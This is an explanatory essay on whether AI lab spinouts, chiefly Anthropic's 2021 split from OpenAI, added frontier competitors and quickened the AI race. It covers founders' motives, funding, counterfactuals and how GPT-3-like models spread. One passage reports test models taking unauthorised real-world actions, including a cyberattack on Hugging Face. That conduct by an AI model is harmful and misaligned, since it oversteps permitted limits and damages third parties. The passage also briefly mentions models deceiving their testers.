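# Whether AI lab spinouts multiplied frontier competitors and intensified the race

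## The 2021 split and what is in dispute

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the American artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic in 2021. Both companies train large AI models and sell access to them. Anthropic's founders said they wanted to build AI more carefully than OpenAI did. Critics reply that another company building the same technology gives all the others a reason to hurry, whatever its founders intend. Researchers have kept leaving the leading labs to start new ones, so the dispute now extends beyond these two firms, but Anthropic is still the example most people use.

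A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that match or come close to the best in the world. A spinout is a new company whose founders left an existing lab, with or without that lab's agreement. Anthropic is both. Most spinouts never become frontier labs, because few companies can get enough skilled researchers, computing power and money.

Engineers train a language model by having a program predict the next word across an enormous body of text and correct its internal settings after each miss. This runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and much can go wrong. Little of the know-how it requires comes from reading papers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3, lists who did what. Some people wrote the training infrastructure, others tuned the company's computing clusters to run the largest models efficiently,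 and two worked on predicting how much a bigger model would gain.

The money mostly goes on chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. He put the funds raised so far at $141 billion and the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Founders who leave a lab take only their skill with them and then have to find the chips and the money. It matters a good deal to the dispute whether their investors would otherwise have backed the old lab, some other newcomer, or nothing in AI.

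### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 its leaders restructured it as a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and later that year Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a research report by Guo, Ao and colleagues. Dario Amodei, who ran much of OpenAI's research, had bargained over the terms of that deal. Under the "merge and assist" clause in its charter, OpenAI would stop competing with another developer and help it instead if that developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

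Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker reconstructed what happened next, partly from Amodei's notes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By their account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei, whose top demand had been to preserve a promise not to race, went on to found OpenAI's chief competitor.

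Amodei's group was meanwhile building the models that made OpenAI well known, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. According to the contributions list in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Amodei "designed and led the research". Tom Brown and Ben Mann helped build the large models and ran the early training experiments. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant language model would keep improving and used scaling laws (regularities linking a model's size and data to its performance) to help decide how big to make it. Jack Clark, who worked on policy, helped write the paper.

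All six left for Anthropic, along with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Amodei's sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Alec Radford, whose earlier work was the basis for the GPT series, stayed at OpenAI, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had set the direction of research jointly with Amodei. After the split, both organisations had people who knew from experience how to train a model like GPT-3, though each group had lost colleagues it used to rely on.

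OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December in a friendly tone. It said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that Altman looked forward to collaborating with them. Counts of how many people left vary by source and date. Press reports in 2021 listed Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine others, while Guo and colleagues count 14 people besides Dario Amodei who eventually joined the project.

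On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The sum was about an eighth of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI two years before. Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but that the goal was to build more capable and general systems and then deploy them. The company set the money aside for research that needs a lot of computing power. These plans clearly went beyond those of a think tank. Anthropic earmarked a second round, of $580 million, for large-scale experimental infrastructure, which was further evidence that it intended to build such systems.

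### Why they left

The founders have given two reasons for leaving OpenAI, safety and trust, and their emphasis has shifted from the first towards the second. In a 2022 conversation that Matuschak transcribes in *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes, Dario Amodei described a group inside OpenAI that was making a focused bet on "scaling plus safety" and came to want a whole organisation devoted to it. In a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that the disagreements about safety were real but "not sufficient to leave" on their own. He said it was hard to stay because he felt that the people in charge were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed.

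Both statements come from a party to the dispute, and the later one comes from the head of a company that was about to sell shares in competition with OpenAI. *Empire of AI* (2025) gives an account in which the two parts are hard to separate. In that account, the founders took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation far more seriously than Altman did, so they saw his evasiveness over the Microsoft deal as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary executive behaviour.

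Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Hagey (2026), in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, accepts that the founders had concerns about safety but adds "power and credit" to the reasons for the split. In her account, much of the conflict was about Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. Brockman wanted to work on the language models, but Dario Amodei didn't want him involved. Daniela Amodei, who was leading that project with Radford, offered to step down from it rather than let Brockman join. Dario Amodei also felt that Altman underplayed his role, and he got angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him.

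By 2020 Altman was accusing the siblings of organising negative feedback about him to the board. They denied it, and the argument ended in shouting. When Altman went to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not work with Brockman.

Hagey names no source for most of these scenes, and people on both sides had reasons to tell them in their own favor. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can sincerely disagree about how to handle a dangerous technology and also resent a colleague. Hagey reports two such disagreements. Amodei thought of quitting years earlier, when OpenAI's leaders briefly considered selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. In his last weeks there, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies with "public-good" companies and recommending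 a mix of 25% market and 75% public-good. Anthropic fits the description of a safety-motivated split, a spinout whose founders gave the old lab's handling of AI risk as a main reason for leaving, because the description depends on the reasons they gave.

The difference between these motives matters a lot for blame, because splitting a lab out of wounded pride and thereby endangering other people is worse than doing so after an honest attempt to reduce the danger. It matters much less for the effect on the race. A company that Amodei founded out of spite would have hired the same people and bought the same chips, and OpenAI's managers would have had the same reasons to watch its releases.

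The founders' motives still matter because they are some evidence of how a lab will behave once it has money and customers, and because they bear on whether the founders could have stayed. A different organisational structure might have kept them if the main obstacle was Brockman, but probably not if it was a settled distrust of Altman.

### Three claims that are often run together

When people say that the split "fuelled the race" they may mean any of the following:

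1. Spinouts raised the number of contenders, that is, of labs whose models rivals must take into account when they decide what to build and when to release it.
2. Spinouts quickened progress in what AI models can do.
3. Spinouts lowered the share of effort that goes into safety, the work of keeping models from causing harm.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic's participation in the race "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher ...". "Sooner" is about the pace of progress, while "with a higher probability" could follow from the pace, from neglect of safety, or from both. The word "racing" also makes pace and safety easy to confuse, because it means developing faster, or spending less on safety, than a lab would if it had no rival to fear, and a lab can do either without the other.

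A hypothetical case shows how much the claims differ. In it, the world has only one frontier lab, which has 100 researchers, 20 of them working on safety, and releases a better model every twelve months.

Suppose first that 40 people, eight of them safety researchers, leave a lab and start another whose models compete with the old lab's. There are now two contenders instead of one, and each lacks people the other has. The best model in the world still improves once every twelve months, and a fifth of the researchers at each lab still work on safety.

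Suppose instead that five engineers leave, one of them from safety, and start a company that sells software for training models more cheaply. The lab buys the software, and its next model arrives after nine months. Progress has sped up without adding a frontier competitor, and 19 of the remaining 95 researchers, again a fifth, work on safety.

Or suppose that ten safety researchers leave to make film-editing tools and the lab does not replace them. No rival has appeared, and the 80 people who build the models work at the same pace as before. But the share of the lab's researchers who work on safety has dropped from a fifth to a ninth.

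In real splits, though, the claims may well be true together. More contenders could plausibly make labs more afraid of falling behind, and that fear could make them hurry and skimp on safety. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out this mechanism and then gives reasons to doubt each link. One is that dividing a company can make its people less productive in total (the limiting case is everybody working alone). Another is that labs may also compete on safety, to attract staff or because they expect regulation. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, since a count of new labs does not measure speed and a faster release schedule does not by itself show that any lab cut safety work.

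### Compared with what?

Nobody seriously disputes that Anthropic competes hard. By June 2026, City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* described it as OpenAI's closest competitor, with a valuation of $965 billion that put it ahead of OpenAI's last reported figure. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported in March that OpenAI was taking in revenue at a rate of $25 billion a year and Anthropic at more than $19 billion, when in 2025 OpenAI's revenue had been roughly three times Anthropic's. Goldman also holds that competition has already weakened safety commitments at both companies. From here it is tempting to argue as follows:

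1. Anthropic competes hard with the other frontier labs.
2. Hard competition makes labs race.
3. Therefore the split made labs race more than they otherwise would have.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. It also requires that the other labs would have faced weaker competition without Anthropic, which is the point in dispute. The effect of the split is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and records exist only of what happened.

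Suppose pressure from Anthropic led OpenAI to release a model six months early. If Google, or a newcomer backed by Anthropic's investors, would otherwise have led OpenAI to release it five months early, the split accounts for one month. If nobody else would have applied pressure, the split accounts for all six, even though Anthropic competes equally hard in both cases. The most disputed real case is whether OpenAI rushed ChatGPT's release in 2022 because of Anthropic.

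The split's effect on the race also depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed, the people who designed GPT-3 would have kept building OpenAI's models with Microsoft's money, and OpenAI might have moved faster than it did. Or the feuding that Hagey describes might have slowed everyone down. It is hard to be confident about which would have happened.

Similarly, Anthropic's careful safety work does not show that the world is safer because the company exists, since the same researchers might have done that work at OpenAI. The same person can also judge Anthropic's conduct and its effect on the world differently. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is racing as fast as it can towards the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that this plan is deeply flawed, but grants that the company has "probably counterfactually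 improved" some of its competitors' safety practices.

There are roughly three views on the effect of the splits. The first is that safety-motivated splits sped up the race by turning colleagues into rivals who then had to keep pace with each other. The second is that the competitors would have emerged anyway, and that without Anthropic, some other company would have taken its place and exerted much the same pressure.

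The third is that a careful rival makes the race safer, because other labs copy its good practices or look bad when they don't. This is Anthropic's own position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top" and says it could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Amodei concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He and a critic like Samin therefore disagree less about speed than one would expect. They disagree about whether Anthropic's influence on other labs' safety practices is large enough to make up for the acceleration.

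## The view that safety-motivated splits sped up the race

The cleanest statement of the case against safety-motivated splits is still the LessWrong question, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*. It concerns any AI lab that splits in two, with Anthropic as the example, and the worry is about transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Step by step, the argument goes:

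1. After a split, people who used to cooperate compete.
2. Competing labs hurry, so transformative AI arrives sooner.
3. Labs in a hurry neglect their safety work more than their work on capabilities (what models can do).
4. Safety research outside the labs does not speed up to match.
5. Therefore the split makes a catastrophe more likely.

A critic of the splits can give up either the second or the third step of this argument and still keep the conclusion. Suppose it takes ten years of research, mostly outside the labs, to learn how to control such a system, and eleven years to build one. If a split leads to one being built in year nine, it arrives a year before researchers know how to control it, even if every lab keeps the same share of its staff on safety. A split that doesn't change the date still raises the risk if it makes labs careless.

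### Colleagues become rivals

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of this argument. *Empire of AI* reports that Anthropic's founders thought they had to leave OpenAI soon because their own scaling laws implied that training a frontier model would cost more and more. One person who left with Amodei said the group was "on a clock". That deadline suggests they planned to train frontier models themselves, since they would not have faced it if they only wanted to study other companies' models. In the book's account, Amodei also often used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" in Anthropic's meetings.

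Most of the doubts in the LessWrong question concern the second step. One is that a divided company gets less done in total. That would be a good objection if the people and money were fixed, but both companies kept hiring, and investors kept funding the new one. Lost know-how probably set each side back some months, but after that there were two growing teams instead of one.

Competition may speed up plain engineering, such as training a larger version of the same kind of model, but slow the lucky discoveries people make when they have no deadline. If transformative AI still needs a breakthrough, a race might even delay it. Anthropic's founders can't easily use this argument to defend their split, because according to *Empire of AI*, Amodei had come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI by the time of GPT-2, though probably not the only thing it needed.

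Rivals may also stop publishing sooner, which slows down everyone else. This argument has some support. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up the field. But its founders had already published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper while they were at OpenAI, and secrecy does little to slow the labs that are already ahead.

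In any case, Anthropic did not act for long as if it meant to stay behind. A month after that statement, TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons in public. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped American labs would agree to deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, and he thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on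 making models more capable.

Coxon is a good witness to what people at the two labs believe. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up money to say it. However, he had been at the company for only four months and still holds equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His account is therefore evidence for the second step of the argument, but a prediction about the third.

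Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, began his reply to Coxon with "Jacob is correct here". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

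But he agreed only in part. He wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he also clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future ones that repeatedly improve themselves. None of these remarks is about whether competition with OpenAI has made the danger worse.

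Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, came closer to that subject in a thread quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026). Speaking for himself, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had expressed similar unease in July by signing a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

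Fear of a competitor is the mechanism that the second step needs, but neither Marks nor Coxon attributes it to a single rival. Coxon spoke to Axios of "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and a company that fears both would still fear China if OpenAI disappeared.

### What hurry does to safety work

The best evidence for the third step is a change in Anthropic's rules. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if the risks grew too high. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic removed its pledge to halt. The new rule comes very close to the definition of racing, because Anthropic need not delay when a rival is level with it, even if the danger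 is one that would make it delay if it had no rivals. However, the rival could be anyone, so the change doesn't by itself count against the 2021 split.

Some evidence points against this view. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reports that both labs then paused some training to investigate, which one would not expect of companies racing as fast as they could. Still, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

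Competition on safety, the counterweight suggested in the LessWrong question, works best for the kinds of safety that outsiders can see. Customers notice when a chatbot misbehaves, and regulators can check whether a lab has published a policy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab did its final internal tests properly before a release. Coxon feared that a lab under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process", and competition for customers does little to prevent that.

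The LessWrong question states the fourth step in half a sentence and offers no evidence for it. The step is too simple, because some safety research can't begin until the models exist. Studying how a model deceives its testers, for example, requires a model that can deceive them. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. Faster progress therefore lets some safety work happen sooner.

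But the argument only requires safety research to fall behind, which seems likely. Researchers have to run experiments, find out they were wrong and try again, and some of this takes time however good their tools are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki works for one of the competing labs, so he has little reason to exaggerate how far behind the safety work is.

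### Investors, imitators and recruits

People who hold this view name three ways besides direct rivalry that a split could speed up the race. First, a new lab gives investors another place to put their money. Jaan Tallinn had doubts about this even as he led Anthropic's first funding round. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that it was great to have a lab focused on safety but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up development. His policy as an investor had been to "displace money that doesn't care". By 2023 he thought the policy had failed, though he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs.

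Tallinn's policy and his worry are in tension. If his money displaced an indifferent investor's, he added little to the race, because Anthropic would have been funded anyway, but if the company depended on his money, he displaced nobody. The first is more likely for a sum like $124 million, since prominent AI researchers could raise money quite easily by 2021. Later investments in Anthropic mattered more to the race. Google invested $300 million and Amazon $8 billion, and backing Anthropic let a cloud company support a rival to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, without building one from scratch.

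A successful split also sets an example. Some critics think Elon Musk's xAI and the start-up Inflection raised such large sums because Anthropic had intensified competition. ChatGPT's success seems a simpler explanation, since it showed investors that huge numbers of people would use these models.

The remaining channel is reputation. People who worry about AI may join Anthropic because they trust it to be careful, and critics point out that the company can then put them to work on capabilities. If they would not have done that work at another lab, Anthropic's reputation adds skilled workers to the race. Coxon chose Anthropic for its greater emphasis on safety, according to Huxiu, but he had been doing the same kind of work at OpenAI, so his move only shifted a capabilities researcher from one lab to another.

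White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a commentator who describes OpenAI as "bleeding huge amounts of talent to Anthropic". Much of that may be the same sort of transfer between labs. Anthropic's reputation adds to the race only when it draws in people who would otherwise have left the field or stuck to safety research, and it is hard to know how many such people there are.

### OpenAI as the earlier case

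OpenAI was itself founded because Musk and Altman did not want Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, to reach AGI first. In a May 2015 email to Musk, made public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 in much the same way, with OpenAI among the companies that others could not trust.

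Critics have blamed that decision for much of what followed. The *'Anthropic' directory* on gwern.net lists a history of these events that The New York Times published in December 2023. According to the history's subtitle, the people most afraid of AI's risks decided that they should be the ones to build it, and then "Distrust Fueled a Spiraling Competition".

OpenAI was not a spinout of Google, but its precedent helps the acceleration view, because a lab founded out of caution ended up pushing its rivals. OpenAI sped up the field by doing something that Google had declined to do. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and Google had far more money than OpenAI, yet it did not bet on making such models enormous. *Empire of AI* concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. Anthropic entered to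 do what OpenAI was already doing, so it is harder to argue that Anthropic's arrival changed the course of events as much.

### The founders' record at OpenAI

Some critics within the AI safety community say that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development twice, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI before the split and then by competing with OpenAI.

Most of the facts behind the first charge come from *Empire of AI*. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei answered that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the model, so that it would have a lead over less careful developers. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

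The same group's work may also have helped OpenAI get money from Microsoft. Bill Gates had been the only holdout there against investing, and a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 persuaded him just enough. The critics argue that without these researchers, OpenAI might have had neither the model nor Microsoft's billion dollars. They guess that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

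To support the second charge, critics point to two Anthropic releases. In July 2023, its model could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024, Anthropic was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser, though the agent worked rather badly. The critics concede that neither release was a major advance and that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI with its releases.

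One reply is that early scaling may have made the world safer. Computer chips improve every year, so if everyone had ignored large language models for another decade, the first company to try could have gone quickly from weak systems to very strong ones, with little time to study the ones in between. But the boom in language models also led Nvidia to produce more and better chips, which took away some of the time that early scaling was supposed to provide. It is unclear which effect is larger.

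The first charge has a more serious problem, which appears when we compare the worlds with and without the split. The founders did all their work before 2021 as employees of a single lab, so none of it can count as harm from a split. And the more Amodei's group had done to make OpenAI fast, the more speed OpenAI lost when they left. Anyone who blames the split has to show that the two groups moved faster apart than they would have together.

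### Was Google already supplying the pressure?

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI that other companies were not already applying. Google was far richer than either of them. In a field with many strong competitors, each lab faces pressure whatever any one of the others does, so little might have changed without Anthropic.

The strength of this objection depends on the year. After GPT-3, according to *Empire of AI*, DeepMind moved more resources into language models. But Google's leaders did not take up a proposal by Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool computing power for one giant model. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and Chinese companies treated the approach as one project among several. This changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI labs, and Mark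 Zuckerberg turned Meta's resources towards catching up.

For nearly two years after the split, OpenAI had few rivals that were fully committed to its own approach, and one of them, Anthropic, was made up of people who had built GPT-3. If Anthropic ever added competitive pressure that no other lab did, it was probably during this period.

Anthropic had nothing on the market in those years, which weakens the acceleration view. The company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, and Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released the chatbot much earlier. An unreleased model puts pressure on a competitor only if the competitor's managers know about it or suspect it exists. The argument for that period therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI knew when it decided to release ChatGPT.

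The field was more crowded from 2023, but a single lab could still matter, because a lab that wants to keep its lead can wait only as long as its nearest rival allows. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead of Google and one month ahead of Anthropic. It can spend one month on extra safety tests without losing first place, or six if Anthropic did not exist. If Google were instead the nearest rival, one month behind, removing Anthropic would give OpenAI no extra time.

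Some critics argued in mid-2023 that Anthropic was the only lab close to OpenAI in what the public could use. That described 2023 better than 2026, when Stanciuc counted Anthropic among the three most capable AI companies. Governments have also added pressure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reports.

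Even where Anthropic did push OpenAI into releasing a product early, it could have sped up transformative AI by much less. A lab that ships three months ahead of plan may only be showing the public what it already had, while its research continues at the same pace. Early products do attract money and researchers, which could extend a small head start. But if the money would have come three months later anyway, the race as a whole probably gets no more than about three months shorter.

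## The view that the competitors would have emerged anyway

On the view that rivals would have emerged anyway, the history of AI would differ in little more than some names and dates if Amodei's group had never left OpenAI. OpenAI had already published how it built GPT-3, investors had money for people who could do the same, and several other organisations were building large language models. On this view, one of those organisations would eventually have become a replacement entrant, a competitor that takes the place a spinout would have filled.

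Someone who holds this view can accept most of the case against the splits, including that rivals make each other hurry and that hurrying hurts safety work. But they think the number of rivals did not depend on what a dozen or so people did in December 2020. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration* includes this idea and infers that if a competing lab is inevitable, a split does harm only by creating it earlier. The split also does some good if the new lab does more safety work, relative to its work on capabilities, than the lab that would otherwise have appeared.

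### Who else built models like GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). By August 2022 other groups had published at least ten language models of roughly that size or larger.

| Published | Developer | Model | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Huawei and partners | PanGu-α | 200 |
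| August 2021 | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | 178 |
| October 2021 | Inspur | Yuan 1.0 | 245 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 |
| December 2021 | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 |
| January 2022 (paper) | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 |
| May 2022 | Meta | OPT-175B | 175 |
| July 2022 | BigScience, an international research collaboration | BLOOM | 176 |
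| August 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | GLM-130B | 130 |

The most important evidence for this view is Gopher, a DeepMind language model that was better than GPT-3. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models*, in December 2021, but it had finished the model in December 2020, the month OpenAI announced Amodei's departure. So when the founders left, OpenAI already had a competitor that could beat its best published model, and the split can't have contributed to that.

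Even Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was building its own large language model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes how Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia trained a model three times the size of GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, launched Jurassic-1 in August 2021, and Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3* (2021) presented it as a direct challenger to GPT-3. AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-1 technical details and evaluation* (2024) calls the model "inspired by OpenAI’s pioneering work on GPT-3".

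The sizes of the Chinese models can mislead. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large models that Chinese groups released between 2020 and 2022. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers stopped training early. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) puts the computing used to train PanGu-α at 796 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day of work at a quadrillion calculations per second), against 3,640 for GPT-3. Inspur's own model, Yuan 1.0, took 4,095, so the company trained at GPT-3's scale about 17 months after OpenAI's paper. Ding and Xiao give two computing figures for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, one almost equal to GPT-3's and the other less than a seventh of it.

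Still, a lab that can train such a model hardly competes with OpenAI if it keeps the model to itself. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. Google also held back its conversational model, LaMDA, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that ethical concerns were the biggest reason. In 2021 OpenAI therefore had plenty of potential competitors but very few actual ones. The inevitability view is right only if some of those potential competitors became actual ones without Anthropic's help.

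### How long copying took

In his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier tried to measure how such models spread. He compiled case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models from public documents and conversations with about 30 experts. For each model, he asked what had hindered and helped its developers, and whether they had deliberately copied GPT-3, made a variation on it, or reached the same idea independently. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" only if its training used at least 10²³ calculations, about a third of what GPT-3 used, which excluded PanGu-α.

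He found that a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, existed after seven months, but that nobody who set out to reproduce GPT-3 succeeded until Meta published OPT-175B, after 23 months. Meta then gave approved researchers the model, and *OPT* (2022) says Meta also disclosed the training code and a logbook of the work.

Even that success was doubtful. Cottier counted OPT as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% lower on 14 benchmarks, but in January 2023 he added a note saying that it was very likely significantly worse overall. Meta, one of the richest technology companies in the world, had OpenAI's paper and still needed two years to make a model that probably wasn't as good. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips. These cases weaken the view that many rivals to OpenAI were about to appear.

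The main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Computing got cheaper quickly. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and Meta about $6 million for OPT. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, a third of GPT-3's 1,287.

Expertise in training large language models was scarce, but a group with about $10 million for computing could have matched GPT-3 in 2022 with only about four people who had two years' experience of such training between them. Anthropic's first funding round was twelve times that $10 million. Another team with as much money as Anthropic could therefore have matched GPT-3 fairly easily. But GPT-3 was two years old by then, so matching it would not have worried OpenAI.

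Cottier's most useful finding for the inevitability view is that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers for a model like GPT-3, but learned from OpenAI's papers how useful it would be and how predictably making it bigger would help. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. Cottier's best guess is that the papers sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between one and 18 months. He also guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have found the same thing about six months later.

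These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of cases, and he stresses how uncertain they are. But they concern events before the split. Google and DeepMind learned what they needed from papers that Amodei's group wrote while still at OpenAI, and would have learned it whether or not the group left. If even GPT-3 sped up those two companies by only about half a year, it is hard to believe that a new lab with no product sped them up by much more in 2021 or 2022.

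### Was the money waiting?

By 2023 large companies were looking for AI labs to back. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list the big technology companies that had invested in several labs. Alphabet, Salesforce and Zoom had invested in Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia in Inflection, and Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce in Cohere. Some of these companies backed more than one lab. Such investors would probably still have put money into AI if Anthropic had not existed.

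But money alone doesn't create a frontier competitor. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive but serving each extra customer costs very little. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs the furthest. Talent and chips are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among weaker models and only one or a few companies at the top.

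If they are right, another start-up with Anthropic's money might well have ended up among the weaker competitors, as most start-ups did. An already large company could then have taken Anthropic's place at the top, or the place could have stayed empty. The inevitability view is more convincing about Google, which had its own chips and money and needed no investor's permission, than about another start-up taking Anthropic's place.

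### Chinese labs as independent entrants

China offers the best test of whether competitors arise without people from OpenAI. Researchers at Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in 2019, and it began releasing language models in March 2021, before Anthropic announced its first funding round. The state has often supplied the computing power that start-ups elsewhere get from investors. For example, Peng Cheng Lab, which is sponsored by a provincial government, helped train Baidu's Titan. *PanGu-α* (2021) describes training on 2,048 of Huawei's own processors, though Ding and Xiao found only three models out of 26 whose developers said they had not used Nvidia's chips.

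The number of strong Chinese labs has since grown. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Alibaba was developing its Qwen models long before DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. With so many labs, one founding team doing something else would have made little difference.

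It is harder to say how close Chinese models are to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what models can do, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

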